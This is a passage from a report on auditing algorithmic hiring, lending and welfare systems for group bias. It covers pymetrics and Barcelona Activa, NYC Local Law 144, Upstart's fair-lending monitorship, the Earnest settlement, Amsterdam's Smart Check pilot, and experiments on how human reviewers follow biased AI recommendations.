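Every group passed when the positions were pooled. Within positions, the average ratio for Black applicants was 0.84, so a typical position was close to the limit. The positions that remained after correction received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. If Black applicants to these positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 applications would have gone forward. For Asian applicants, who applied in much greater numbers, the shortfall was 29,320 applications.

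The adverse impact was mostly racial. After correction, only 17 positions showed adverse impact against women, and one against men. But Black women fared worse than the separate figures for race and gender suggest. About 44% of their applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. The 2020 auditors had agreed not to examine combinations of race and gender.

Bommasani and colleagues could not see how pymetrics had developed its models, so any explanation of why models that had passed at 0.8 later fell below it is tentative. Chance in the original test probably explains a small part of the drop. With 2,000 people in each ethnic group and about half of them passing, a measured ratio of 0.85 has a lower bound of just over 0.80. More likely, the applicants for a particular job differed from the bias group, which pymetrics had drawn from its whole database. Repeated revision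 against one test set may also have produced models that suited that set better than they suited anyone else. Testing again on the first few hundred real applicants for each position would remedy both problems.

About 60% of applicants did not state their race, so Bommasani and colleagues expect their totals to understate the problem. The number of people affected is probably understated, but the ratios could be too high or too low if applicants who state their race differ from those who don't. Only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country, and over half gave none, so the study applies an American standard to many people whom American law doesn't cover.

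The study also treats "not recommended" as a rejection. This is reasonable for positions that drew 2,404 applications on average, but the researchers had no records of whom employers interviewed or hired. They also could not tell whether the recommended applicants did better work, which an employer would have to show in court. The data are old, and another company acquired pymetrics in August 2022, so the results do not describe any tool on sale today.

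Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told HR Dive that the result surprised her because she had expected pymetrics' algorithms to be "an example of best practice". She said buyers tend to take an audit at face value and that employers should find out whom their software screens out for each position.

### Rejection by every employer

An applicant rejected by one employer has less reason to expect a different result from the next if both use the same vendor. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 pymetrics models that more than one company used, so a person who applied to two companies that shared a model would get the same score from both. Few people did this. More often, applications were linked because pymetrics stored each applicant's game results and reused them for any application within 330 days, so one poor performance could affect every application in that period.

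Among people who applied to four positions, the models rejected 10% from all four. If the decisions had been independent, each with the average rejection rate of 41.8%, the figure would have been about 3%. Among people who applied to ten positions, the models rejected 4% from all ten, compared with about one person in 6,000 if the decisions had been independent. That 4% is only about 20 applicants out of 522. The result for four applications is much more reliable because it is based on nearly 36,000 people.

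For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed the 83,000 fictitious applications that Kline, Rose and Walters had sent to large US companies, and found that repeated rejection was no more common than independent decisions would predict. They suggest that the excess of repeated rejections at pymetrics may be peculiar to screening by a single vendor. The comparison doesn't quite prove this, because Kline's team had designed its fictitious applicants to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. Weak applicants would be rejected more often than average even if ten unconnected recruiters judged them. Without a separate measure of ability, researchers can't tell from the data how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes.

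A simulation shows more clearly how much the choice of job matters. At the researchers' request, pymetrics scored a random sample of applicants on 495 of its models, which produced usable results for 939 people. Each got at least 52 recommendations, but people don't apply for every job. When the researchers limited each person to models that shared applicants with the ones that had actually scored them, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, whereas it would have taken ten if the decisions had been independent.

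An employer testing its own software can't detect this pattern because it sees only its own applicants. The vendor could detect it before launching a new model by scoring the same panel of test applicants with that model and all its existing ones, then reporting how many applicants every model rejects.

### Barcelona's employment agency

At pymetrics, the software alone produced the recommendation. Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, uses software to search for candidates but leaves the choice to its staff. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited roughly 497,000 of the agency's records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy.

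The process has seven stages. An employer sends in a vacancy, and the agency assigns it to an analyst. The analyst turns the requirements into keywords and filters, and TalentClue, a platform from an outside vendor, searches the candidate database. The platform returns a list of profiles, and the analyst picks a shortlist from it. The employer then interviews and hires.

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, which corresponds to an impact ratio of about 0.93. This reassuring figure compares only the start and end of the process, and it is uncertain because the agency did not systematically record what happened after it sent out a shortlist. The shortlists are better documented, and they show gaps in the better jobs.

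| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.5% | 9.4% | 1.01 |
| Salary from €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.7% | 8.1% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.1% | 11.7% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.0% | 11.9% | 0.76 |

The process also matched women to lower-paid vacancies, with an average minimum salary of €16,492, compared with €17,639 for men. Women's matches paid less in 15 of the 20 sectors, and the difference was statistically significant in 12. Differences in the industries where men and women look for work therefore explain only part of the gap.

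The gap between men and women was widest among candidates aged 46 to 55, where analysts shortlisted 13.3% of men and 10.4% of women. The records included no one over 55, although that group makes up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force. Galdón-Clavell acknowledges that someone may have removed them when preparing the data. If not, the agency or its search filters had excluded the whole age group, and comparing selection rates would not have revealed it.

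The agency could not find out what caused these gaps. TalentClue's vendor did not tell the agency or the auditor how the platform matches and ranks people, or whether anyone had tested it for bias. The platform lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but the agency kept no record of which filters or keywords they used and did not know whom the search had left out. The cause could be the software, the analysts, the employers' requirements or the candidates' qualifications, on which the audit had no data.

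An analyst may reasonably leave someone off a full-time shortlist if the person has asked for part-time work. Candidates' preferences could therefore contribute to the full-time gap, and Galdón-Clavell goes too far in ruling them out on the grounds that analysts do the matching. An auditor could separate these requests from bias only if the records included them.

The gap between men and women also shrank, from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to under 1.3 in 2022. Part of the drop came from analysts shortlisting fewer candidates, about 18% at the start and 9% at the end, because lower rates leave less room for a gap. But the impact ratio also rose, from roughly 0.7 to 0.87. An auditor who looked only at 2017 would have reached the opposite verdict from one who looked only at 2022, even though, as far as the audit could establish, nobody had deliberately changed the system.

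Galdón-Clavell concludes that deployers should monitor their systems continuously. Her firm, Eticas, carries out audits and so would benefit from more of them, but the Barcelona figures support her advice. The easiest part would be logging the keywords and filters used in each search. The agency could then rerun old searches with one filter removed and see who that filter had excluded.

### New York's audit law in practice

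Pymetrics and Barcelona Activa both cooperated with researchers. New York City's Local Law 144 was supposed to produce results from employers that would not volunteer them, but few have appeared. Galdón-Clavell cites a 2024 study in which Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from about 5%. Of those audits, 96% reported impact ratios above 0.8.

The other 95% didn't necessarily break the law. An employer without a published audit may be ignoring its duty, may have no such software, or may have decided that its software falls outside the city's narrow definition. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, a situation Wright's team called "null compliance".

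The high pass rate is no more informative, because employers with poor ratios can treat their tools as exempt or stop using them before the audit is due. The published audits are therefore likely to come from the employers with the best results. Pooling can also produce a pass. Pymetrics would have reported a ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants in an audit that combined all its positions. A later analysis, which Galdón-Clavell also cites, described 116 public audits as "incomplete evaluations of algorithmic bias".

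The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

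The department also relied on complaints, but few could reach it. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's 311 hotline, operators misrouted 75% of them. Better call handling would not be enough, because applicants are often unaware that AI has screened them, according to a Comptroller's newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The worst offenders, employers that neither post an audit nor send the required notice, are therefore the least likely to attract complaints.

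DLA Piper reports that the department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview companies and have them demonstrate their tools. Demonstrations could help settle whether a tool falls under the law, since that depends on how much weight recruiters give its output. The department would still have to choose which companies to visit, and could start with the customers of vendors that sell screening software, whether or not those customers have posted anything.

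Enforcement may be getting tougher. Sam Levine, former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner at the start of 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities and notes that the department has more money, more staff and a new data analysis division. The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Levine has also stressed enforcing existing laws as part of the city's approach to AI, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. It is still unclear whether this will lead to fines under Local Law 144.

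### Audits of online platforms

The European Commission, rather than the platforms themselves, designates which large platforms need a yearly audit under the Digital Services Act. The auditor reaches a separate conclusion on each of the platform's duties. The platform must publish the auditor's report, and the first reports appeared in late 2024.

| Conclusion | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Positive | The auditor is reasonably sure that the platform complied |
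| Positive with comments | The platform complied, but the auditor recommends improvements or has remarks on the benchmarks it used |
| Negative | The platform did not comply |

A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that fails to publish one required detail can get the same overall result as one that ignores users' complaints. Anyone interested in moderation has to look up the conclusions on individual duties, such as explaining removals and handling complaints.

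The Act sets no error margin for these conclusions, so auditors choose a threshold and must explain it. EY, which audited Google's services, used 5% as a general margin in its first reports. That margin can be sensible for checking whether a platform sends out its notices, but it is a poor test for bias, because the error rate in a language with few users can be much higher than the overall rate.

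Suppose a platform mishandles 2% of complaints in most languages but 30% in one language that accounts for 5% of all complaints. Its overall error rate is 3.4%, which is within the margin. Pooling results across languages causes the same problem as pooling them across jobs.

The Act gives auditors grounds to look further. Platforms must handle complaints without discrimination, and their assessments of discrimination risks must consider regional and linguistic differences. But the platform must make the assessment, and an auditor can review whether it did so properly without measuring wrongful removals in two dialects or comparing error rates between communities. A positive conclusion on these duties is therefore not equivalent to passing a bias test.

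Measuring the gap between languages would require larger samples. If an auditor checks 60 randomly chosen complaints and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 5%. But in the example, only about three of those 60 would be in the badly served language, and there is a one-in-three chance that the auditor would find no errors in those three. For the same assurance in each of the EU's 24 official languages, the auditor would need to check 60 complaints per language, or 1,440 in total, and more wherever an error turned up.

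## Case reports from lenders and a city welfare office

Three case reports show what organisations do once they know of a gap between groups. The audits of pymetrics and Barcelona's employment agency measured such gaps but reveal little about the response. Upstart, a US lending platform, opened its data to an independent monitor, and the two then disagreed over how much accuracy a fairer model could lose. Earnest, a US student lender, settled with an attorney general who alleged that it had never tested its models for adverse impact. Amsterdam tested a welfare fraud model, corrected it, tried it on real applicants and dropped it.

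Cases like these can show how people negotiate an acceptance criterion and what follows a failed test. They aren't evidence of how common either is, because each became public for an unusual reason (pressure from advocacy groups, a state investigation or a records request).

### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

When a model approves one group much less often than another, the lender can look for a different model that predicts repayment about as well with a smaller gap in approval rates. The lender first has to know which group each applicant belongs to, but outside mortgages, US lenders generally may not ask applicants their race, so they estimate it. A common method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which the CFPB has used in its own supervision, according to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024).

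The method estimates an applicant's race from her surname and address. Suppose 40% of people with her surname are Black and 60% are white, so the odds that she is Black are 2 to 3. If her neighbourhood has three times as large a share of the country's Black population as of its white population, the odds triple to 2 to 1. The lender then counts her as 0.67 of a Black applicant and 0.33 of a white one.

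Estimates like this can hide much of a gap. Suppose a lender approves 40% of Black applicants and 60% of white ones, wherever they live, for an impact ratio of 0.67. If applicants can be sorted by name and address only into two equal pools, one 80% Black and the other 80% white, the lender approves 44% of the first pool and 56% of the second. Weighting each applicant by the estimated probability of being Black or white gives approval rates of 46% for Black applicants and 54% for white ones, and the measured ratio of 0.87 passes the four-fifths rule.

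After measuring the gap, the lender trains many versions of the model, for example by dropping different combinations of inputs or changing the settings that control how the model learns. It then plots each version's accuracy against its impact ratio and discards any version that another one beats on both. Among the remaining versions, a smaller gap comes with lower accuracy, as in this invented example, where every model approves 500 of 1,000 white applicants.

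| Model | Accuracy | Impact ratio | Black applicants approved, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 88.0% | 0.78 | 390 |
| A | 88.0% | 0.80 | 400 |
| B | 87.6% | 0.86 | 430 |
| C | 86.5% | 0.93 | 465 |

A lender that accepts no loss of accuracy chooses A. If the current model's accuracy varies by about half a point from one test sample to the next, a lender that accepts any model within that range chooses B and approves 30 more Black applicants per 1,000. Both can say they searched for an alternative and adopted the best one they found.

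### The missing repayment records

The accuracy figures for all four models are limited because the lender can test the models only on borrowers whom its earlier models approved. Rejected applicants leave no repayment records. Suppose B would approve 40 people whom the current model rejects. B's accuracy figure would be the same whether they all repaid or all defaulted, because they aren't in the test data.

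The same records train the next model. If the old model wrongly rated some applicants as high risks and the lender turned them down, the lender has no repayment records from them that could correct the error.

A lender can learn how some of the applicants it would normally reject would repay by approving a small random sample of those just below its cut-off. If its model predicts 24 defaults among 200 such borrowers and only 12 default, the model has probably overstated their risk. The lender has to pay for the defaults, though, and borrowers who can't repay may end up worse off than if it had refused them. Credit bureaus can also show how rejected applicants repaid other lenders, but not what would have happened to people who got no loan anywhere.

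### Upstart and its monitor

Upstart's model uses applicants' education, among other inputs, to predict whether borrowers will default or repay early, and its partner banks use the results to approve and price consumer loans. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that otherwise similar applicants paid more if they had attended colleges that mainly serve Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed this, but that December it agreed with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax test its model.

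Under the agreement, which the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020) has posted, the monitor was to look for less discriminatory alternatives that "maintain" the model's predictiveness. The agreement didn't specify how much accuracy a model could lose and still meet that condition.

The monitor searched for alternatives if a group's impact ratio was below 0.90 and the gap was statistically significant, a stricter trigger than the four-fifths rule. Only Black applicants fell below this threshold, in data from both 2021 and early 2022. The monitor didn't assess Native American or multiracial applicants because the estimates of race were too unreliable for these groups. It found no single input that was a close proxy for race, so there was no obvious variable to remove. However, its method could not detect proxies that the model created by combining inputs.

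Most of the candidate models lost too much accuracy or failed to narrow the gap. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022) concentrates on two and compares them with the model Upstart was using. The public version leaves out the exact impact ratios.

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Impact ratio for Black applicants | Improved | Improved to at least 0.90 |
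| Change in the number of accepted loans | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Change in expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |
| Monitor's view | Would probably have recommended it | Would not have recommended it |

Upstart earns a fee on each accepted loan, so either model would have raised its direct income, while its partners would have borne the expected loss. The profit estimates assume that the current model predicts perfectly, which the monitor doubted because its tests suggested that all three models overestimated defaults. The monitor also couldn't count the income from good borrowers whom Upstart had always rejected.

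The monitor based the acceptable error on how much the current model's average error would vary between sets of test data. The standard error was 10 points. The monitor reasoned that Upstart had been willing to use a model with that much uncertainty, so an alternative within 10 points would serve the business about as well. Model 2 met that standard, but Model 4 did not. Model 2 also identified defaulters as well as the current model did, so its extra error probably came from predicting early repayment, which costs investors interest but does not harm borrowers.

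Another experiment suggested that small increases in error seen in testing might disappear in use. The monitor trained a simplified model and a less discriminatory alternative on loans made before December 2018. The alternative's error was 8.9 points higher on loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points higher on loans from early 2019. This evidence is weak because it covers only one quarter and because the monitor had used data up to 2021 to decide which inputs to drop, which gave the alternative an unfair advantage.

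Upstart rejected the monitor's standard and compared the two models directly on the same samples. In an invented example, the current model's error on five samples is 100, 120, 90, 110 and 130, and the alternative's is 105, 124, 96, 115 and 135. The averages are 110 and 115. Under the monitor's method, the alternative is close enough because the 5-point gap is smaller than the standard error of the first average, which is about 7. Under Upstart's method, it fails because its error is 4 to 6 points higher on every sample.

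Upstart's method is better for finding out whether a loss is real. A model that is 5 points worse on every sample is worse for investors, even if some samples are hard for both models. The monitor wanted to know whether the loss was large enough to matter, but its interval is a poor measure of that because it depends on how much testing the lender does. Using 15 samples instead of five cut the permitted loss for Upstart's model from 10 points to about 5, which the monitor thought too narrow.

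Relman Colfax also argues that a lender can't plausibly call a loss unacceptable if it ignores equal losses elsewhere. That argument partly supports Upstart, which typically replaced its model only for a gain of at least 1 point and so had some reason to care about a 4.8-point difference. But a rule that allows no loss would exclude nearly every alternative, because developers tune the current model to do as well as possible on one measure of accuracy and most alternatives will do slightly worse on it. The monitor warned that even elaborate testing could become "window-dressing" under such a rule.

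The parties could have set the largest acceptable financial loss before the search began. By the monitor's estimate, Model 2 would have met a limit of 4% of expected profit but not one of 2%. The parties would still have had to argue about the limit, but it would have been a number that investors and civil rights groups both understand.

Upstart did not adopt Model 2. It had updated its own model before the monitor finished, so the monitor could only recommend that it repeat the search on later versions. By the time the monitorship ended in March 2024, Upstart had adopted the 0.90 trigger and improved the tests it ran before each update. It had not adopted the standard for accuracy, arguing that its investors were too sensitive to accuracy. Because of the cost, it planned to use its newest search method for reducing adverse impact only when a ratio fell below 0.80. Upstart said its own approach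 could reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this.

Upstart called the gap "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities" in a statement quoted in National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. Those inequities may well have caused the gap, but the monitor had shown that the choice of model also affected its size.

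### How far a search has to go

No US court or agency had set a threshold for an acceptable loss when the monitor studied the question, and the CFPB's removal of the effects test makes a federal threshold for consumer loans less likely. Industry critics object to the search itself. They argue that a duty to search never ends because a lender can always train one more model, and that a plaintiff with more computing power can always find a model the lender missed.

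Theory supports part of this objection. In *Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Benjamin Laufer, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas proved that finding a model with a smaller gap at a given level of performance is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it quickly in every case. But they found that search strategies that need little computation often work well. A lender that searches can therefore usually find a better alternative, though it can't promise to find the best one.

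The groups' repayment rates also limit what a search can achieve. If 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay, a perfect model approves exactly those people and has an impact ratio of 0.67. With 1,000 applicants in each group, any model that reaches 0.8 must make at least 80 mistakes, for example by approving 80 people in group B who will default. Real credit models already make far more mistakes than that, so they can usually exchange some errors for others.

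Luck is a more practical problem, as it is when a vendor submits one version after another. Suppose a lender trains 200 versions of a model that all have a true ratio of 0.78, and chance moves each measured ratio by about 0.02. If the errors are independent, the highest measured ratio will be about 0.83. Versions of one model usually share much of their error, so the overestimate would be smaller, but the lender still needs to test the chosen version on new applicants.

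A written plan deals with most of the complaint about endless searching. The lender could commit to training 500 versions of the model, or to stopping once 100 in a row bring no improvement, and record the results. In the final report, Upstart and its critics jointly asked regulators to explain what kind of search they expect.

Industry also objects that choosing a model because it approves more Black applicants is a decision based on race. The lender does use estimates of race to compare the models. However, the chosen model applies one rule to everyone and does not use race as an input, unlike a system with separate cut-offs for each group. The objection is weakest when a lender drops an input that adds almost nothing to accuracy, because the lender could defend that change without mentioning race.

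It is stronger against adjustments that refer to race directly. Before the monitor began its tests, Upstart had started to group colleges by their graduates' income. It rescaled the income figures so that colleges where one racial minority made up at least 80% of students had the same average as the rest. The adjustment removed an average disadvantage for those colleges, but it treated two colleges with the same graduate income differently because of their students' race.

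Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2024), in *Modernizing Fair Lending*, object to the target of these searches. They argue that a narrow focus on equal approval rates and prices has discouraged useful machine learning, and that fair lending should also consider how accurately a model identifies creditworthy people in each group. A model that is less accurate for one group can reject many of that group's good borrowers. But a lender that adopts this measure relies even more on its incomplete repayment records.

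### What Massachusetts required of Earnest

Upstart could refuse the monitor's main recommendation because the monitor only gave advice. Earnest had to accept binding terms in an agreement with the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, which announced it on July 10, 2025, in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). Earnest denied the allegations and admitted no violation.

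The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, its settlement with Earnest, sets out the allegations. Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the average default rate at each applicant's college. The state alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Until June 2023, Earnest also automatically rejected applicants who had neither citizenship nor a green card, without considering whether they could repay. The state said that Earnest had not tested its models or its staff's decisions for such effects.

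Human overrides had been part of the problem. Until 2018, underwriters could override the model on approval and price, and Earnest had no written policy on exceptions and did not routinely record them. For example, an underwriter could give a discount to an applicant at a top law firm even if the model recommended a higher rate. The state alleged that Earnest designed a later model at least partly to replicate these discretionary decisions. If a lender trains its next model on overrides, they can also affect later applicants.

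The settlement requires Earnest to:

- test its underwriting models and automatic rejection rules for discrimination every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee;
- stop using colleges' default rates and rankings, and stop automatically rejecting people without a green card;
- train underwriters in discrimination law, check their decisions every year and control their overrides;
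- keep records of each application's inputs, prediction, result and price, and of any later default; and
- correct the problems it finds, report to the attorney general and then submit annual reports for three years.

These terms would catch several of the alleged failures. Massachusetts can enforce the duty to test, and the attorney general can demand the raw data. But the terms set no minimum impact ratio, so Earnest must decide for itself how large a gap is too large. Upstart's monitor did propose numbers, though it couldn't enforce them. The terms also don't mention less discriminatory alternatives. A new model can trigger a test, but the settlement doesn't require Earnest to finish the test before using the model.

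### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam set criteria for its Smart Check model before launch and stopped the project when the model missed them. When people apply for welfare there, a caseworker flags suspicious applications for investigators, who can demand bank records and visit applicants' homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Smart Check was meant to take over the flagging. The city wanted to use it to investigate fewer people, find more faulty applications and treat groups fairly.

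The model used 15 inputs, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out sex, nationality and age. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. More than half of those cases had merited investigation, but caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of people, so the model learned from an unrepresentative group.

The city chose to equalise the share of everyone in each group who was wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives figures for the first version that show how much this choice mattered.

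| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who didn't merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. Among people whose applications didn't merit investigation, non-Dutch applicants were 70% more likely to be flagged. The city's measure understated their disadvantage because such people made up a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants than of Dutch applicants. However, among the people the model flagged, it was wrong more often about Dutch applicants.

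The city first ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. It also measured its caseworkers' bias, which few organisations do. To correct the model, it changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applicants who had merited investigation, it gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less. It did the reverse among those who hadn't merited it.

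| Stage | Bias by nationality | Bias by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often | Wrongly flagged women more often |
| First model | Wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30% more often, and non-Western ones almost twice as often as Western ones | Wrongly flagged men 14% more often |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Almost none | Still wrongly flagged men more often |
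| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often | Wrongly flagged women 22% more often |

The correction narrowed the gap it targeted, but by one measure it widened the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Before the pilot, the city told the public in the *Researchworthiness* entry of the Dutch Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics.

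In the 2023 pilot, the model scored nearly 1,600 real applications. Its bias reversed direction, and it flagged more people than the city had hoped. According to both journalistic accounts, it was no better than caseworkers at finding cases worth investigating. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold for flagging was too low. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations, but a low threshold would not explain why the bias reversed.

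Chance might explain part of the gap. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would be 12.2%, which gives a z-score of only about 1.4. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the same relative gap would give a z-score of about 2.1. A pilot of this size can detect a large bias but can't establish whether a moderate one is real.

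The accounts also disagree about the comparison with caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed the same applications as the model. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the two could not be compared during the pilot. According to the register, an employee checked the applications that the model flagged. Openresearch.amsterdam, a platform for research on the city, is more favourable than the journalists. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and that wrongful flags fell, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Shadow testing, in which caseworkers judge every application without seeing the model's score, would have allowed a direct comparison.

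The pilot's manager, Paul de Koning, said the city couldn't "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate. He and others wanted about another year to improve it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city couldn't be certain of preventing discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. In effect, they required evidence that the model did not discriminate, as an equivalence test does, and treated an uncertain result as a failure. By then the city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

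In March 2022, a council of welfare recipients and their advocates had asked the city to stop. It considered using so much personal data disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed some of the inputs the council criticised but went ahead with the pilot. The council's main objection was to profiling applicants at all, so a better result on bias would not have resolved it.

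Stopping the model also returned the decisions to caseworkers, whom the city's analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this a decision in itself. The city never held its caseworkers to the standard it had applied to the model, and by mid-2025 it had postponed a promised report on staff bias several times.

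## Experiments on people who review AI recommendations

Amsterdam dropped its fraud model without establishing whether caseworkers who saw the model's scores would treat applicants more fairly than caseworkers who didn't. An experiment can answer that kind of question more clearly than a pilot, because researchers randomly assign people to decide with or without the software's advice and then compare the results. Reviewers can make mistakes by following bad advice, which is called automation bias, or by rejecting good advice out of prejudice. Two large experiments produced conflicting results about which is more common.

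### Recruiters and bankers in Italy and Germany

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on 1,411 human resources and banking professionals. First, 528 members of the public from the same two countries as the professionals played applicants. They added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They also received a loan that tripled in value and decided how much to pay back. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. They earned more if the people they chose had solved more sums or repaid more.

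About a third of the professionals decided without software. Another third saw grades from "fair" software, which used only age, education, income and an interview score. The rest saw grades from "generic" software, which also used sex and nationality. Its grades strongly favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told the professionals which software they had, and warned those with the generic software that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

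Reviewers followed the generic software as often as the fair one, but they didn't follow either very often. Even when the software graded one applicant far above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A small influence can still produce a gap between groups if it always favours the same group. If software favoured the man in every pair of a man and a woman, and reviewers chose him 55% of the time, the impact ratio for women would be 45 ÷ 55, or 0.82.

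| Reviewers' choices | No software | Fair software | Generic software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Favoured women | Favoured neither | Male reviewers favoured men |
| Nationality | German reviewers favoured Germans, and Italian reviewers favoured neither | German reviewers still favoured Germans | Reviewers from both countries favoured Germans |

The conference paper states that the generic software turned a preference for women into discrimination against them. The longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), finds that reversal among male reviewers but a weaker effect among female reviewers. In one of its analyses, which covers all reviewers, the generic software mainly cancelled the earlier preference. The effect on nationality was more consistent and was largest among Italian reviewers, who had shown no bias against other Italians when they decided alone.

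Reviewers who had said beforehand that they preferred Germans chose more Germans, and the software neither strengthened nor weakened this tendency. Fair software therefore can't guarantee fair decisions when the reviewer is biased.

Recruiters lost money by ignoring the software. The applicants they chose solved about 60 sums on average, with or without advice, which was no better than choosing at random. If they had always followed the generic software, the average would have been 65. That figure is probably too high, because Gaudeul and colleagues trained the models on the same 528 applicants and had no separate test set. Adding up numbers is also a poor stand-in for a job, and professionals may have had little reason to think the software was suited to the task.

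In interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants distinguished their own biases from those of their employer and of society. They saw their role as representing the employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. Written permission to override the software may therefore achieve little if recruiters believe their managers want them to accept its ranking. Participants also asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

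Reviewers do not reliably report how much they rely on software. Those who said they had relied on it were no more likely than other reviewers to have followed its advice. Reviewers also did not rate the fair software as fairer than the generic software, even though the researchers had told them which was which.

### Résumé screening beside a racially biased AI

Participants in an American experiment followed biased advice much more closely. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025, *No Thoughts Just AI*), a different team from the one that audited pymetrics, recruited 575 people online to screen résumés for 16 occupations and got usable data from 528. Each task showed five candidates: two White men, two equally qualified men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and one plainly unqualified man. Participants had four minutes to choose three to interview.

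Each participant did the task once without advice and three times with simulated AI recommendations. In one of the three, the AI recommended one White and one non-White candidate. In another, it had a moderate bias, as strong as the one the researchers had measured in real language models. In the third, it had a severe bias and recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. Some participants saw bias that matched racial stereotypes, and others saw bias in the opposite direction.

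Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose either two White men and one non-White man, or one White man and two non-White men. Wilson and colleagues therefore report the probability that a participant chose two White men. The selection rates and impact ratios in the table follow from that probability. The figures are for the eight high-status jobs, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner.

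| AI recommendations | Probability of choosing two White men | White men selected | Non-White men selected | Impact ratio of the less selected group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 75% | 75% | 0.99 |
| Balanced | 49% | 74% | 76% | 0.98 |
| Moderate bias towards White men | 75% | 88% | 63% | 0.71 |
| Severe bias towards White men | 90% | 95% | 55% | 0.58 |
| Moderate bias towards non-White men | 25% | 63% | 88% | 0.71 |
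| Severe bias towards non-White men | 9% | 55% | 95% | 0.57 |

The often-quoted finding that people favour the AI's preferred group "up to 90% of the time" comes from the two severe rows, where about nine in ten participants chose two men from the favoured group and one from the other. Readers can easily mistake it for the share of recommendations that people accepted, or the share of selected candidates who were White. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) makes the first mistake more likely by reporting that choices "followed the AI picks around 90% of the time". The right comparison is with the 49% who chose two White men without advice. In low-status jobs, the severe figures were about 85%.

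When the AI was moderately biased, participants favoured each group about as often as it did. When it was severely biased and favoured one group every time, participants favoured that group about 90% of the time. Even participants who called the recommendations poor were strongly affected when the AI favoured non-White men for high-status jobs.

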